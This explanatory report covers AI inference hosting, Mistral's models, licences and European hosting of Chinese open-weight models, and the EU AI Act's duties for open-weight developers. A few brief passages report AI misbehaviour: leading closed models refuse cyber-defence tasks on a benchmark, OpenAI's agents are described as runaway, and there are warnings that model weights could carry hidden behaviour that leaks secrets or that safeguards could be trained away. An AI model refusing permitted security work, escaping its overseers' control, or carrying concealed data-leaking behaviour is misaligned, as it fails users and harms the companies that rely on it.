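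Investors nevertheless expect the specialists to do well. In June Baseten was raising money at a valuation of up to $13 billion (Dina, 2026, *Baseten raises $1.5bn at up to $13bn for AI inference*), and it has since raised $3 billion at $30 billion (TrustList, *Baseten raises $3bn Series G at $30bn to run companies' own models*). Fireworks was valued at $17.5 billion in July and by October was reportedly seeking a valuation of $30 billion to $40 billion. The case for these valuations is that companies will train their own specialised models (Dina, *Fireworks raises $1.5bn to build specialized intelligence*) and stay with the host that helps them do it.

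Their revenue is still small. Fireworks disclosed a revenue rate of $1 billion a year in July, compared with $68 billion for Anthropic in the third quarter. If Fireworks was serving 40 trillion tokens a day at the time, it earned about 7 cents per million. The average can be this low because much of an agent's traffic is stored text, which costs the host little to process. Fireworks's revenue is small for a $40 billion valuation unless volume keeps growing very quickly.

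### Does any region have a lasting advantage?

Electricity prices have little effect on a host's costs. Eight H200s need about 12 kilowatts, including cooling, which costs $0.60 an hour at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour and $1.80 at 15 cents. The $1.20 difference is 5% of the $24 hourly rent, or about 3 cents per million tokens. Losing half its customers would add 20 times as much to a host's cost per token. Cheap power matters more in determining where companies can build large data centres.

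Engineering skill matters a great deal, as the two hosts with the same list price but very different storage rates show. That skill depends more on the company than on its country. Much of the software that hosts use is open source, and any host that downloads DeepSeek's weights benefits from their efficient design.

The clearest American advantage is access to chips. American hosts can buy Nvidia's newest chips, while Chinese companies have to rent them abroad, smuggle them or use Huawei's weaker ones. This advantage could shrink if Washington relaxed its export rules or Huawei's output improved. American hosts have no such advantage over those in Europe or Japan, which can buy the same chips and mainly struggle to find enough customers to keep the chips in use.

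## Mistral: European models and European hosting

The French company Mistral AI trains its own language models and runs them for customers on servers in Europe. Since August 2026 it has also hosted Chinese open-weight models there. Its customers want sovereign AI, meaning models, data and servers that a country or company controls without depending on a foreign supplier. Mistral offers part of that, but its chips are American and some of the models it sells are Chinese.

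### From Mistral 7B to Large 3

Arthur Mensch, a former Google DeepMind researcher, founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who had both worked at Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). Its first two models, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, gave Europe its early lead in downloads. Early in 2024, Mistral changed course and sold its first flagship only as a service, including through Microsoft's cloud.

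| Model | Release | How customers got it |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | download, Apache 2.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | download, Apache 2.0 |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | service only |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | download for research; commercial use needed a paid licence |
| Mistral Medium 3 | May 2025 | service, or installation under contract |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | download, Apache 2.0 |
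| Mistral Small 4 | March 2026 | download, Apache 2.0 |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | download, with a licence that restricts hosts |

Alibaba has mostly kept its small models open and its largest closed. Mistral has moved back and forth between open and closed releases, and systems-analysis.ru's *Mistral AI* advises against calling its whole range open source. Competition probably explains Mistral's return to open flagships. Customers pay for a closed model only if it is better than what they can download, and after DeepSeek released R1, Mistral's closed models had little advantage over free ones.

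The Chinese lead also affected how Mistral built its models. Le Recul, a French site that checks AI companies' promises, reports in *Mistral héberge désormais un modèle chinois* that researchers compared the published settings of Large 3 and DeepSeek's V3 and found the same design. Both models have 61 layers and represent each token with 7,168 numbers, but Mistral halved the number of experts and made each one twice as large. Mistral also used its own tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens, which suggests that it trained the model from scratch rather than from DeepSeek's weights. Mistral had published a mixture-of-experts model a year before V3 came out, so both companies have drawn on shared ideas. The Decoder's *Paris-based Mistral releases Large 3* notes that DeepSeek had released a better version of its own model the day before Large 3 came out.

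### How good Large 4 is

Mistral Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion weights. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) describes it as a mixture of experts that sends each token to four of 128 experts, plus one that processes every token. It uses 52 billion weights per token, or 49 billion without the parts that convert text into numbers and back. *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Mistral trained it for two months on about 3,800 Nvidia Blackwell chips in its own European data centres, drawing about 10 megawatts. That is about 5.5 million chip-hours, twice what DeepSeek used for V3, on chips more than twice as fast.

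Customers could try a preview from 6 October, and Mistral published the weights on 29 October. In between, it continued reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from feedback. Mistral says this raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the test of command-line work, from 28% to 41%. The best Chinese model in its comparison, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 40%.

The table sets that result beside scores on Artificial Analysis's general index in October and November.

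| Model | Country | General index | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (proprietary) | United States | 58 | 60% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 46 | 67% |
| GLM-5.3 | China | 32 | 40% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | China | 32 | 31% |
| Mistral Large 4 | France | 26 | 41% |
| Muse Spark Open | United States | 25 | 6% |

Mistral's one-point lead over GLM-5.3 is too small to mean much, and it lasted only six days, until Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Large 4 is well behind the Chinese leaders on the general index and about level with Meta's Muse Spark Open. It was briefly the best open-weight model from outside China, until Thinking Machines and Amazon published stronger ones.

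Mistral also advertises the model for cyber defence. Its head of science, Pierre Stock, told Nolan that it was the best open-weight model for such work, but two other open-weight models score higher on Mistral's own chart. On an index that tests whether a model can find, reproduce and repair software flaws, Large 4 scored 51%, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro 56% and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 57%. Large 4 has the highest score of any model on one part of the index, but Maier notes that several leading closed models score near zero there because they refuse the task. A company that has to test its own systems may still care more about whether a model refuses than how skilled it is, as Hugging Face's staff did in July.

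Large 4's efficiency is a better selling point. It matched GLM-5.3 on an index of programming tasks with 47% fewer tokens. *Mistral Large 4* (Cornelißen, 2026) puts the average cost of a task on the general index at $2.06, compared with $5.01 for GLM-5.3 and $0.60 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek's model scores higher than Large 4 and costs less than a third as much. Mistral charges $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens, about half what it listed for the preview three weeks earlier.

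Mistral also published a compressed version that stores its weights in Nvidia's 4-bit format. At half a byte each, the 1.05 trillion weights take up about 525 gigabytes. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they fit on four Nvidia B200 or B300 chips, which is half a standard server. Kimi K3 needs two servers of the older H200s, so a hospital or ministry that wants a large model in its own building could run Large 4 much more cheaply.

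### A licence aimed at hosts

Most companies can use and change Large 4, and sell products built on it, without asking Mistral. A company needs a separate licence for commercial use of the model if any part of its group sells "model as a service". This means giving customers access to a model through an API or hosted endpoint and letting them largely control the inputs, settings or training data. Passing requests to a model that somebody else runs does not count.

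Moonshot's rule for Kimi K3 is similar but applies only above $20 million in revenue, while Mistral's applies to hosts of any size. Cornelißen also finds the boundary unclear for products that let customers write almost any prompt, and advises companies building such products to ask Mistral first.

EUrouter's *GLM 5.2* lists eight European hosts that sell the Chinese model, including Mistral and the French cloud company Scaleway. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, so the hosts didn't need its permission to sell it. The seven hosts other than Mistral would need permission from Mistral, their competitor, to sell Europe's largest open-weight model.

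Mistral, like Moonshot, uses the clause to stop hosts from undercutting it on a model it paid to train. But the clause weakens one of Mistral's main promises, made in *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, that customers are "never locked into a single vendor's roadmap, pricing or availability". A customer unhappy with Mistral's service can move Large 4 only to its own servers or to a host that Mistral has licensed, whereas it can move GLM-5.2 to any host.

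### What Mistral sells as a host

Most of Mistral's customers run its models in their own data centres or cloud accounts. In *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI*, published on 11 August 2026, Mistral announced a larger hosting business for customers that want it to run the models for them. They can choose whether European or American servers process their requests. A new tier guarantees a level of service that, according to Le Recul, includes 99.5% availability, or at most about three and a half hours of failure a month. Mistral also began selling GLM-5.2 on the same servers and under the same terms as its own models.

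Lacroix, now the chief technology officer, said Mistral chose GLM-5.2 because it was an excellent open-weight model that everyone loved and there was no good reason not to offer it. The choice also makes commercial sense. Mistral charges $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.2, twice its price for Large 4. GLM-5.2 has fewer weights than Large 4 and uses fewer for each token, and Mistral has no training costs to recover on it. Mistral may well earn more per token from the Chinese model than from its own models.

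Mistral marked Z.ai's GLM-5.2 as deprecated on 29 September, seven weeks after the launch, and pointed customers to GLM-5.3, according to Mistral's *Z.ai GLM 5.2* (2026). On 2 December, the day Z.ai released GLM-5.4, Mistral began selling it on European servers only.

Mistral hosts GLM even though it warns customers about Chinese models. Stock told Nolan that China might restrict their export, and that a developer could alter a model so that it leaked a company's secrets. Running GLM on Mistral's servers keeps prompts away from Z.ai, but it does not protect against hidden behaviour in the weights, because Mistral serves the model unmodified.

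### What a European customer gains

A Dutch insurer could use GLM-5.4 through Mistral's European endpoint to sort claims. The claims would not go to China, and no American company would handle the model. If Washington again suspended foreigners' access to a proprietary model, as it did with Claude Fable 5 in June, the insurer's service would continue. Stock told Nolan that banks and other regulated companies ask for this continuity more than anything else.

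Mistral's *Regional inference* describes gaps in the location guarantee. Regional processing costs 10% more, and a customer that does not select a region gets the global endpoint, where Mistral makes no commitment about location. The "European" servers may be in the EU or in EFTA countries such as Norway or Switzerland. Systems elsewhere may still handle account, billing and usage data. Mistral's tools for running agents, processing requests in bulk and storing files do not work on the regional endpoints, so a customer that needs them loses the guarantee for that work. The insurer could sort claims one at a time under the guarantee, but could not upload a year's claims as an overnight batch.

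Mistral can also change its terms. In February 2025 Mistral, which was processing customers' personal data on Google's cloud in Ireland, added the United States to the permitted locations. Schneider (2025), in *Mistral starts processing personal data in USA*, found that the same update removed Mistral's duty to notify customers of such changes. The 2026 endpoints are an improvement because the customer chooses the region.

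Mistral trained Large 4 on Nvidia chips and runs its hosting business on them. An American export restriction could stop the company from adding or replacing servers, though its existing ones would keep running. Such a restriction is plausible because the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have set chip quotas for 17 of the EU's 27 members, including Poland but not France. Europe has some leverage in return, because the Dutch company ASML, which led Mistral's previous funding round, is the only maker of the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, including Nvidia's.

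If Beijing stopped open releases, the insurer could keep GLM-5.4 but would get no successor. China's draft export controls could also delay new models. Mistral probably needed the weights before they were public to sell GLM-5.4 on its release day, and Z.ai might need an ordinary export licence to share weights that early.

The American government could also object. Z.ai is on the US Entity List, and Le Recul notes that four days after Mistral's announcement the government said it would ask its partners to choose sides. The listing does not stop Mistral from using published weights, but it would matter if Mistral wanted to share technology with Z.ai, or if American customers and investors pressured Mistral.

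The insurer's best protection against all of these is that it could download GLM-5.2 or Large 4 today and keep it. Mistral's hosting saves it the cost of buying servers, and if the hosting fails, the insurer can run the weights elsewhere.

### Paying for a gigawatt

In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Samsung led the round, and a fund backed by the European Commission was one of the co-leaders (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*). The other investors included Luxembourg's government, Nvidia and several American funds, so the funding for Europe's sovereign AI company is only partly European.

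Mensch says Mistral has raised roughly $6 billion in three years, while other laboratories have raised hundreds of billions (Dotson (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for Mistral Large 4*). Anthropic spent roughly $6 billion on compute in about eight weeks of the third quarter. Mistral's revenue is also small. In February 2026 Mensch put it at more than $400 million annualised.

Mistral wants 200 megawatts of computing capacity in Europe by the end of 2027 and up to 1 gigawatt by 2030. In early 2026 it had or was building 44 megawatts. w.media's *Mistral announces AI data center expansion plans, forays into industrial AI engineering* (2026) lists a 40-megawatt training site at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris, and a 10-megawatt inference site nearby. Mistral is also investing €1.2 billion in Sweden. It borrowed $830 million from seven banks for the Paris data centre, according to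 Euronews (2026), and European Business Magazine's *Mistral Raises $830M for Nvidia-Powered AI Centres* reports 13,800 chips there.

A gigawatt would cost roughly $23 billion, nearly four times what Mistral has raised. Large 4's training used about 2.6 kilowatts per chip, so a gigawatt would power about 380,000 chips, and the loan comes to about $60,000 for each chip. The cost would be higher if the loan covered only part of the Paris site.

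To close the gap, Mistral is selling companies European Compute Units, which will become access to data centres it has not yet built. Buyers commit for around five years with no early exit, according to The Next Web's *Five of Europe’s biggest companies just bought compute Mistral has not built*. The first five are ASML, the travel technology company Amadeus, the consultancy Capgemini, the French state investor Caisse des Dépôts and the shipping group CMA CGM. Mistral is trying to secure customers' commitments first so that banks will lend against them, whereas Anthropic has promised its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars and has to find the customers afterwards.

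Customers bear more of the risk this way. The data centres may open late, and AI chips improve a lot in five years. A company that had committed in 2021 to five years of Nvidia's A100, then its best chip, would now be paying for chips with about a seventh of the performance of a B200. Mistral reduces this risk by letting customers spend their units on different products as their needs change. In return for the risk, customers get a place in the queue while chips are scarce.

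Some of the demand comes from companies with a stake in Mistral's success. ASML is an investor, a customer and a buyer of the compute units, BNP Paribas both invests and buys, and Nvidia invests and sells the chips. The demand is still real, since ASML has a use for AI and plenty of money to spend elsewhere. But Mistral's more than 125 large customers, few of which own shares in the company, are better evidence of the wider market than its five anchor buyers.

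### Other European hosts and public projects

Mistral is not Europe's largest seller of AI computing. The table gives plans and contracts from 2025 unless it states another date.

| Host or project | Based in | Chips or power | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | France | 44 megawatts in early 2026; 200 planned for the end of 2027 | more than 125 large companies |
| Nebius | Netherlands | 800 to 1,000 megawatts planned for the end of 2026 | Microsoft ($17.4 billion contract), Meta ($3 billion) |
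| Nscale | Britain | about 200,000 Nvidia GB300 chips for one contract | Microsoft |
| Scaleway | France | a cluster of about 1,000 Nvidia H100s from 2023; B300s for rent in 2026 | European start-ups and companies |
| JUPITER supercomputer | Germany | about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips | researchers and start-ups |

Nebius and Nscale have their headquarters in Europe, but their biggest customers are American. Nebius agreed to serve Microsoft from a data centre in New Jersey, and about half of the chips in Nscale's contract were to go to Texas. The rest were for sites in Norway, Britain and Portugal, where Microsoft would be the tenant. Such contracts bring European companies income and experience, but they add little capacity that European customers can rent without going through an American company.

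Nebius also sells open-weight models, including Kimi K3, by the token. Scaleway is closer to Mistral's idea of sovereignty because it belongs to the French telecoms group iliad and serves mainly European customers, but it is much smaller.

The EU has chosen 19 public "AI factories", which combine supercomputers with support for companies that want to use them. JUPITER, in Jülich, is the most powerful, with roughly 24,000 chips that are each about as fast as an H200. Nvidia attributes 18,000 Blackwell chips to Mistral's first deployment, equivalent to about 41,000 H200s. Start-ups and researchers can apply for time on the AI factories' machines to train or test a model, but a company that needs a model running continuously, such as an insurer, would still have to find a commercial host.

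The EU next plans up to five "AI gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. One of the competing consortia includes the French electricity company EDF, Orange, Capgemini and Scaleway's parent group. If all five were built with chips like the B200, together they would have the computing power of about 1.15 million H200s, slightly more than OpenAI alone had in October 2025.

### Does Europe specialise in efficient inference?

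Europe has too little compute to compete on scale. Epoch AI's 2025 survey of large AI computing clusters attributed about 75% of their performance to the United States and 15% to China, leaving about 10% for the rest of the world, including Europe. European developers therefore have reason to get the most from each chip, but so did DeepSeek, whose models remain cheaper to run than Mistral's.

The evidence on hosts is no stronger. Nebius had the lowest cost per task among the K3 hosts that Artificial Analysis tested, but three American hosts cost at most 13 cents more per task, and two of them were as fast.

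High electricity prices are a disadvantage for hosting in much of Europe. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness found that companies in the EU paid two to three times as much for power as those in the United States. Power is a small cost for a host that rents its chips, but it matters more to a company that owns its data centres. If electricity cost 10 cents more per kilowatt-hour, a chip drawing 2.6 kilowatts would cost about $2,300 more a year to run. The chip itself would cost about $12,000 a year if its price were $60,000 and it lasted five years. Electricity prices help explain why Mistral is building in Sweden, Nebius in Finland and Nscale in Norway, where power is relatively cheap.

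The other half of the claim, that Europeans run models on European servers, depends on whether "European" refers to a server's location or its owner. More than 80% of Europe's digital services depend on American cloud providers, according to European Business Magazine. Many of these providers' data centres are in Europe. The German AI service meinGPT uses a typical mixture of suppliers, listed in its *Security & sovereignty*. It runs GPT on Microsoft's servers in Sweden and France, and Claude and Gemini on Google's in Frankfurt. It runs Mistral's models in France and Sweden, and others on Nebius's servers in Finland. Even Mistral keeps some of its equipment in a Paris data centre owned by the American company Digital Realty, according to MSP Channel's *Mistral AI leverages Digital Realty to expand its AI services across Europe*.

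These arrangements protect customers against different risks. An American cloud provider's data centre in Frankfurt keeps files in the EU, which is enough for many companies. The files are still subject to American law, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data from American companies wherever they store it. The American government can also order those companies to suspend a service. The legal risk is smaller with Digital Realty, which provides Mistral with a building, power and connections, because Mistral controls the servers and the data on them.

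European providers therefore specialise in control rather than efficiency, and American companies can sell some of that control too. Microsoft sells Large 4 through its cloud, and a customer with its own servers can run Large 4 or Amazon's Ergo without a host. Mistral's hosting is most useful to a company that fears losing access to an American service but cannot afford to run a large model itself.

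## How the EU AI Act treats open-weight models

Mistral sells its own Large 4 and Z.ai's GLM-5.4 from the same European servers, but the EU's AI Act gives it far more duties for Large 4 than for GLM-5.4. Mistral developed Large 4, so it has to document the model, account for its training data and manage its risks. Z.ai, in Beijing, has to do that work for GLM-5.4. The Act also exempts the developers of some open-weight models from part of the paperwork, but few of the strongest models qualify.

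The Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Most of it regulates AI systems according to their purpose, such as sorting job applications. A separate chapter covers "general-purpose AI models", which include large language models. That chapter's duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them, through its AI Office, since 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were on sale or available for download in Europe before August 2025, such as DeepSeek's R1, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

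The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, did not delay these dates. Its most important change, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), postpones the rules for high-risk uses. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that those rules now start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

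### Duties and the open-source exemption

The Act places these duties on a model's "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the European market under its own name. Uploading the weights to a website where Europeans can download them counts as putting the model on the market, even if the developer is in China and charges nothing. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a language model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 calculations.

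| Duty | Ordinary model | Model under a free and open-source licence | Model with "systemic risk", whatever its licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | yes | no | yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | yes | no | yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | yes | no | yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | yes | yes | yes |
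| Publish a summary of the training content | yes | yes | yes |
| Test for and reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect the model from theft | no | no | yes |

The exemption is based on the idea that publishing a model makes separate documentation unnecessary. The two copyright duties still apply because the weights reveal little about the training data.

### Which licences qualify

A model qualifies for the exemption only if its licence lets anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute it without paying. The licence can require users to credit the developer or to share modified versions on the same terms. It can also forbid dangerous uses, if the restriction is proportionate and doesn't single out particular groups. A model doesn't qualify if its licence allows only research, requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users, or requires a commercial licence for particular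 uses.

To qualify for the exemption, the developer must publish the weights, a description of the model's design and enough information to use it, including its abilities and limitations. It must not charge for access, even indirectly, for example by offering the model only on its own paid platform or by requiring customers to buy support. It may sell optional extras, including a premium version. Alibaba can therefore sell a better-equipped Qwen on its cloud without losing the exemption for a small Qwen model that anyone can download.

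The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

### The threshold of 10^25 calculations

The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which the Act defines as large-scale dangers, for instance to public health or security, that come from the abilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as having systemic risk.

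Developers must count the computing used for initial training, later training and generating private training examples, even examples they discarded. They can leave out failed experiments, safety tests and the training of a larger model whose answers they used for distillation. An 8-bit calculation counts as much as a 16-bit one, so DeepSeek's low-precision arithmetic does not lower its total.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which may be before training starts. It can argue that the model is still not among the most advanced, but its duties continue while the Commission decides. The developer cannot cite the model's safeguards as a reason to exclude it from the category.

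### Five models under the rules

The table applies the rules to current models. The estimates assume about six calculations per token for each weight used, except those for Mistral Large 4, which are based on chip-hours.

| Model | Licence | Estimated training calculations | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Apache 2.0 | well below 10^25 | exempt from three duties |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | MIT | 2.5 × 10^24 | exempt from three duties |
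| DeepSeek V4-Pro | MIT | about 10^25 | borderline, probably all duties |
| Kimi K3 | custom | probably above 10^25 | all duties |
| Mistral Large 4 | custom | at least 1.3 × 10^25 | all duties |

Even if Qwen3.8-27B used all its weights for every token, it would have needed about 62 trillion training tokens to reach the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 calculations, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. The smallest Qwen3.5 model, with 0.8 billion weights, may not count as general-purpose, because it would reach 10^23 calculations only after 21 trillion tokens.

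V4-Pro's initial training took about 9.7 × 10^24 calculations, or 97% of the threshold. DeepSeek's later training was extensive, so the total probably exceeds the threshold. However, the Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%, so an honest estimate could fall on either side. A small difference in accounting therefore decides whether DeepSeek has two duties or all of them, and the MIT licence does not affect the result.

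Kimi K3 does not qualify for the Act's open-source exemptions, however much computation its training took, because Moonshot's licence sets special terms for large hosts. K3 uses roughly 50 billion weights for each token, so its training would have crossed the Act's systemic-risk threshold after about 33 trillion tokens, as many as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro.

Mistral's terms for hosts disqualify Large 4 in the same way. Judging by its chip-hours, training the model took more than four times the 3.3 × 10^24 calculations used for DeepSeek's V3, if Mistral used its chips as efficiently as DeepSeek did. Mistral could still contest the classification with the reasonable argument that Large 4 is not among the most advanced models, since it scored less than half as high as Claude Opus 5.5 on Artificial Analysis's general index.

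These cases are borderline because the threshold is old. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, traces it to the technology of 2023 and reports that experts and EU governments have urged an update. An internal Commission note from early 2026 listed a review among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Raising the threshold to 10^26 would probably make V4-Pro exempt again. Mistral would no longer have safety duties for Large 4, but it would still have to provide documentation because of the model's licence.

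### When a company that changes a model becomes its provider

A company that trains someone else's model further normally becomes the provider of the resulting model only if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For DeepSeek's V3, that would take about 930,000 GPU-hours on the same type of chip, or $1.9 million at DeepSeek's assumed rental price.

A company that modifies a model often will not know how much computing the original took. The Commission then sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 calculations if the original has systemic risk, which is about as much as V3's entire initial training, and at a third of 10^23 otherwise. The 26 minutes of training that turned a Qwen model into s1 used less than a thousandth of the lower threshold. Anysphere, which gave Kimi K2.5 additional training to make Composer 2, would have to calculate more carefully. A company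 that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own changes and new data. But if the original has systemic risk, the modified version does too, and the company takes on the safety duties.

This rule protects ordinary customers well, but it depends on how much computing power is used to modify a model, not on how dangerous the result is. If someone removed a model's safeguards with a small amount of retraining and published the result, the retraining would fall far below the one-third threshold, so the Act's duties for model developers would not apply to them.

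Hosts have even fewer obligations. If a developer uploads its model to another company's website, the developer remains the provider. By the same reasoning, Z.ai should remain the provider when Mistral sells an unmodified GLM under Z.ai's name. But a host that builds a chatbot on the model is responsible for the chatbot, and since August 2026 has had to tell users that they are talking to a machine.

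### If the developer ignores the Act

If Moonshot did nothing to comply, a Dutch insurer using K3 in its customer service would not inherit Moonshot's duties, but it would lack the documentation the Act entitles it to. The insurer could complain to the AI Office. The Commission could then demand information, test the model, order Moonshot to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Collecting a fine from a company with no European assets would be difficult, and no order could remove copies that people had already downloaded.

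The insurer would be worse off if Moonshot openly excluded Europe. Under the guidelines, when a developer has clearly ruled out use of its model in the EU, a company that builds it into a European product becomes the model's provider. It would then have to document a model it did not train and summarise data it has never seen. Oddly, this leaves European customers legally safer when a developer says nothing than when it warns them off. A company may also not know which model it is using. *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* (Hodge, 2026) reports that regulators worry about buyers not realising that their software relies on Chinese models.

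### Who signed and what the Commission has done

Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary text from July 2025 with chapters on transparency, copyright and safety. The Commission's first list of signatories, from that August, included about two dozen companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, but no Chinese ones. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports. Companies that don't sign have to explain how they comply by other means and can expect more requests for information.

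People often confuse this code with a newer one on labelling AI-generated content, which about 190 organisations had signed by August 2026. Huxiu reports that Meta signed the newer code but Chinese model developers again did not.

On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers in the EU. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes two sets of questions. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent theft, work with outside testers and monitor use. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright law. Some of these companies had not published a summary of their training data, which open-weight developers must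 also publish. The Commission did not name the recipients.

In September a Commission spokesman, asked about OpenAI's runaway agents, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that the AI Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) adds that legal experts dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. One difficulty is that the Act's definition excludes models that a company uses only for research before releasing them.

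No fine or recall appears to have followed by early December. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began. The publicly known safety cases concern American proprietary models, so the Commission has yet to show how it would act against a Chinese developer of open weights.

### Data-protection orders against Chinese apps

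European authorities have acted against Chinese AI services under a different law, the General Data Protection Regulation. In January 2025 Italy's data-protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, after the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. That June, Berlin's data-protection commissioner reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content, because it sent users' data to China without adequate protection.

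Both actions concerned DeepSeek's own app and servers, so neither affects a hospital that runs the weights on its own computers. The hospital must still handle patients' data lawfully, and the way the model was trained could also create a legal risk. In December 2024 the EU's data-protection board concluded that if a developer trained a model unlawfully on personal data, and the model still contains that data, another company's later use of the model may also be unlawful. The board expects companies to make an appropriate check before they adopt a model.

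### Does the Act push Europe towards hosting?

The Act makes hosting a model easier than training one. A European company that hosts GLM-5.4 avoids nearly all the duties that Mistral has for Large 4. That could influence whether a small developer with few lawyers hosts models or trains them.

Europe's shortage of money and chips explains its small share of model training much better than the AI Act does. The Act's duties depend on where a developer sells a model, not where the model was trained, so Mistral would have the same duties if it moved to Texas, and its American and Chinese rivals have them in Europe too. A European start-up that trains a model below the systemic-risk threshold and publishes it under Apache 2.0 has only the two copyright duties. Mistral also trained its largest model after the duties had begun to apply.

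The evidence suggests that companies have withheld models from the EU more because of data protection rules than because of the AI Act. In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its upcoming image-reading Llama models in the EU. It blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment, after a dispute over training on Europeans' posts. The Llama 4 licence, from April 2025, barred companies based in the EU from using the models, but let Europeans use products that others had built with them. This pushes Europe away from building with the models, although Meta's restrictions came before any of the Act's duties for models applied. Tencent's licences for several Hunyuan models also exclude the EU. Most Chinese developers allow use of their models in the EU, and European hosting companies sell access to them.

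### Does it favour open weights?

Below the threshold, the exemption gives open-weight developers a small advantage, because it removes documentation requirements that a competent developer would largely meet anyway. Above it, they get no relief, and some of the duties suit them badly because they cannot monitor or correct a model once people have downloaded it. Özcan and colleagues note that the Code of Practice takes this into account and calls for such developers to focus on safeguards before release and on warning the companies that build on their models.

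European companies also have reasons to choose open weights that don't depend on the Act's exemption. Huxiu reports that Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen into its software for managing product designs, and that the Estonian company Floxy cut its costs by about 92% by moving to DeepSeek's V3. It also cites the American order that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June, which probably helped open-weight models in Europe more than the Act has.
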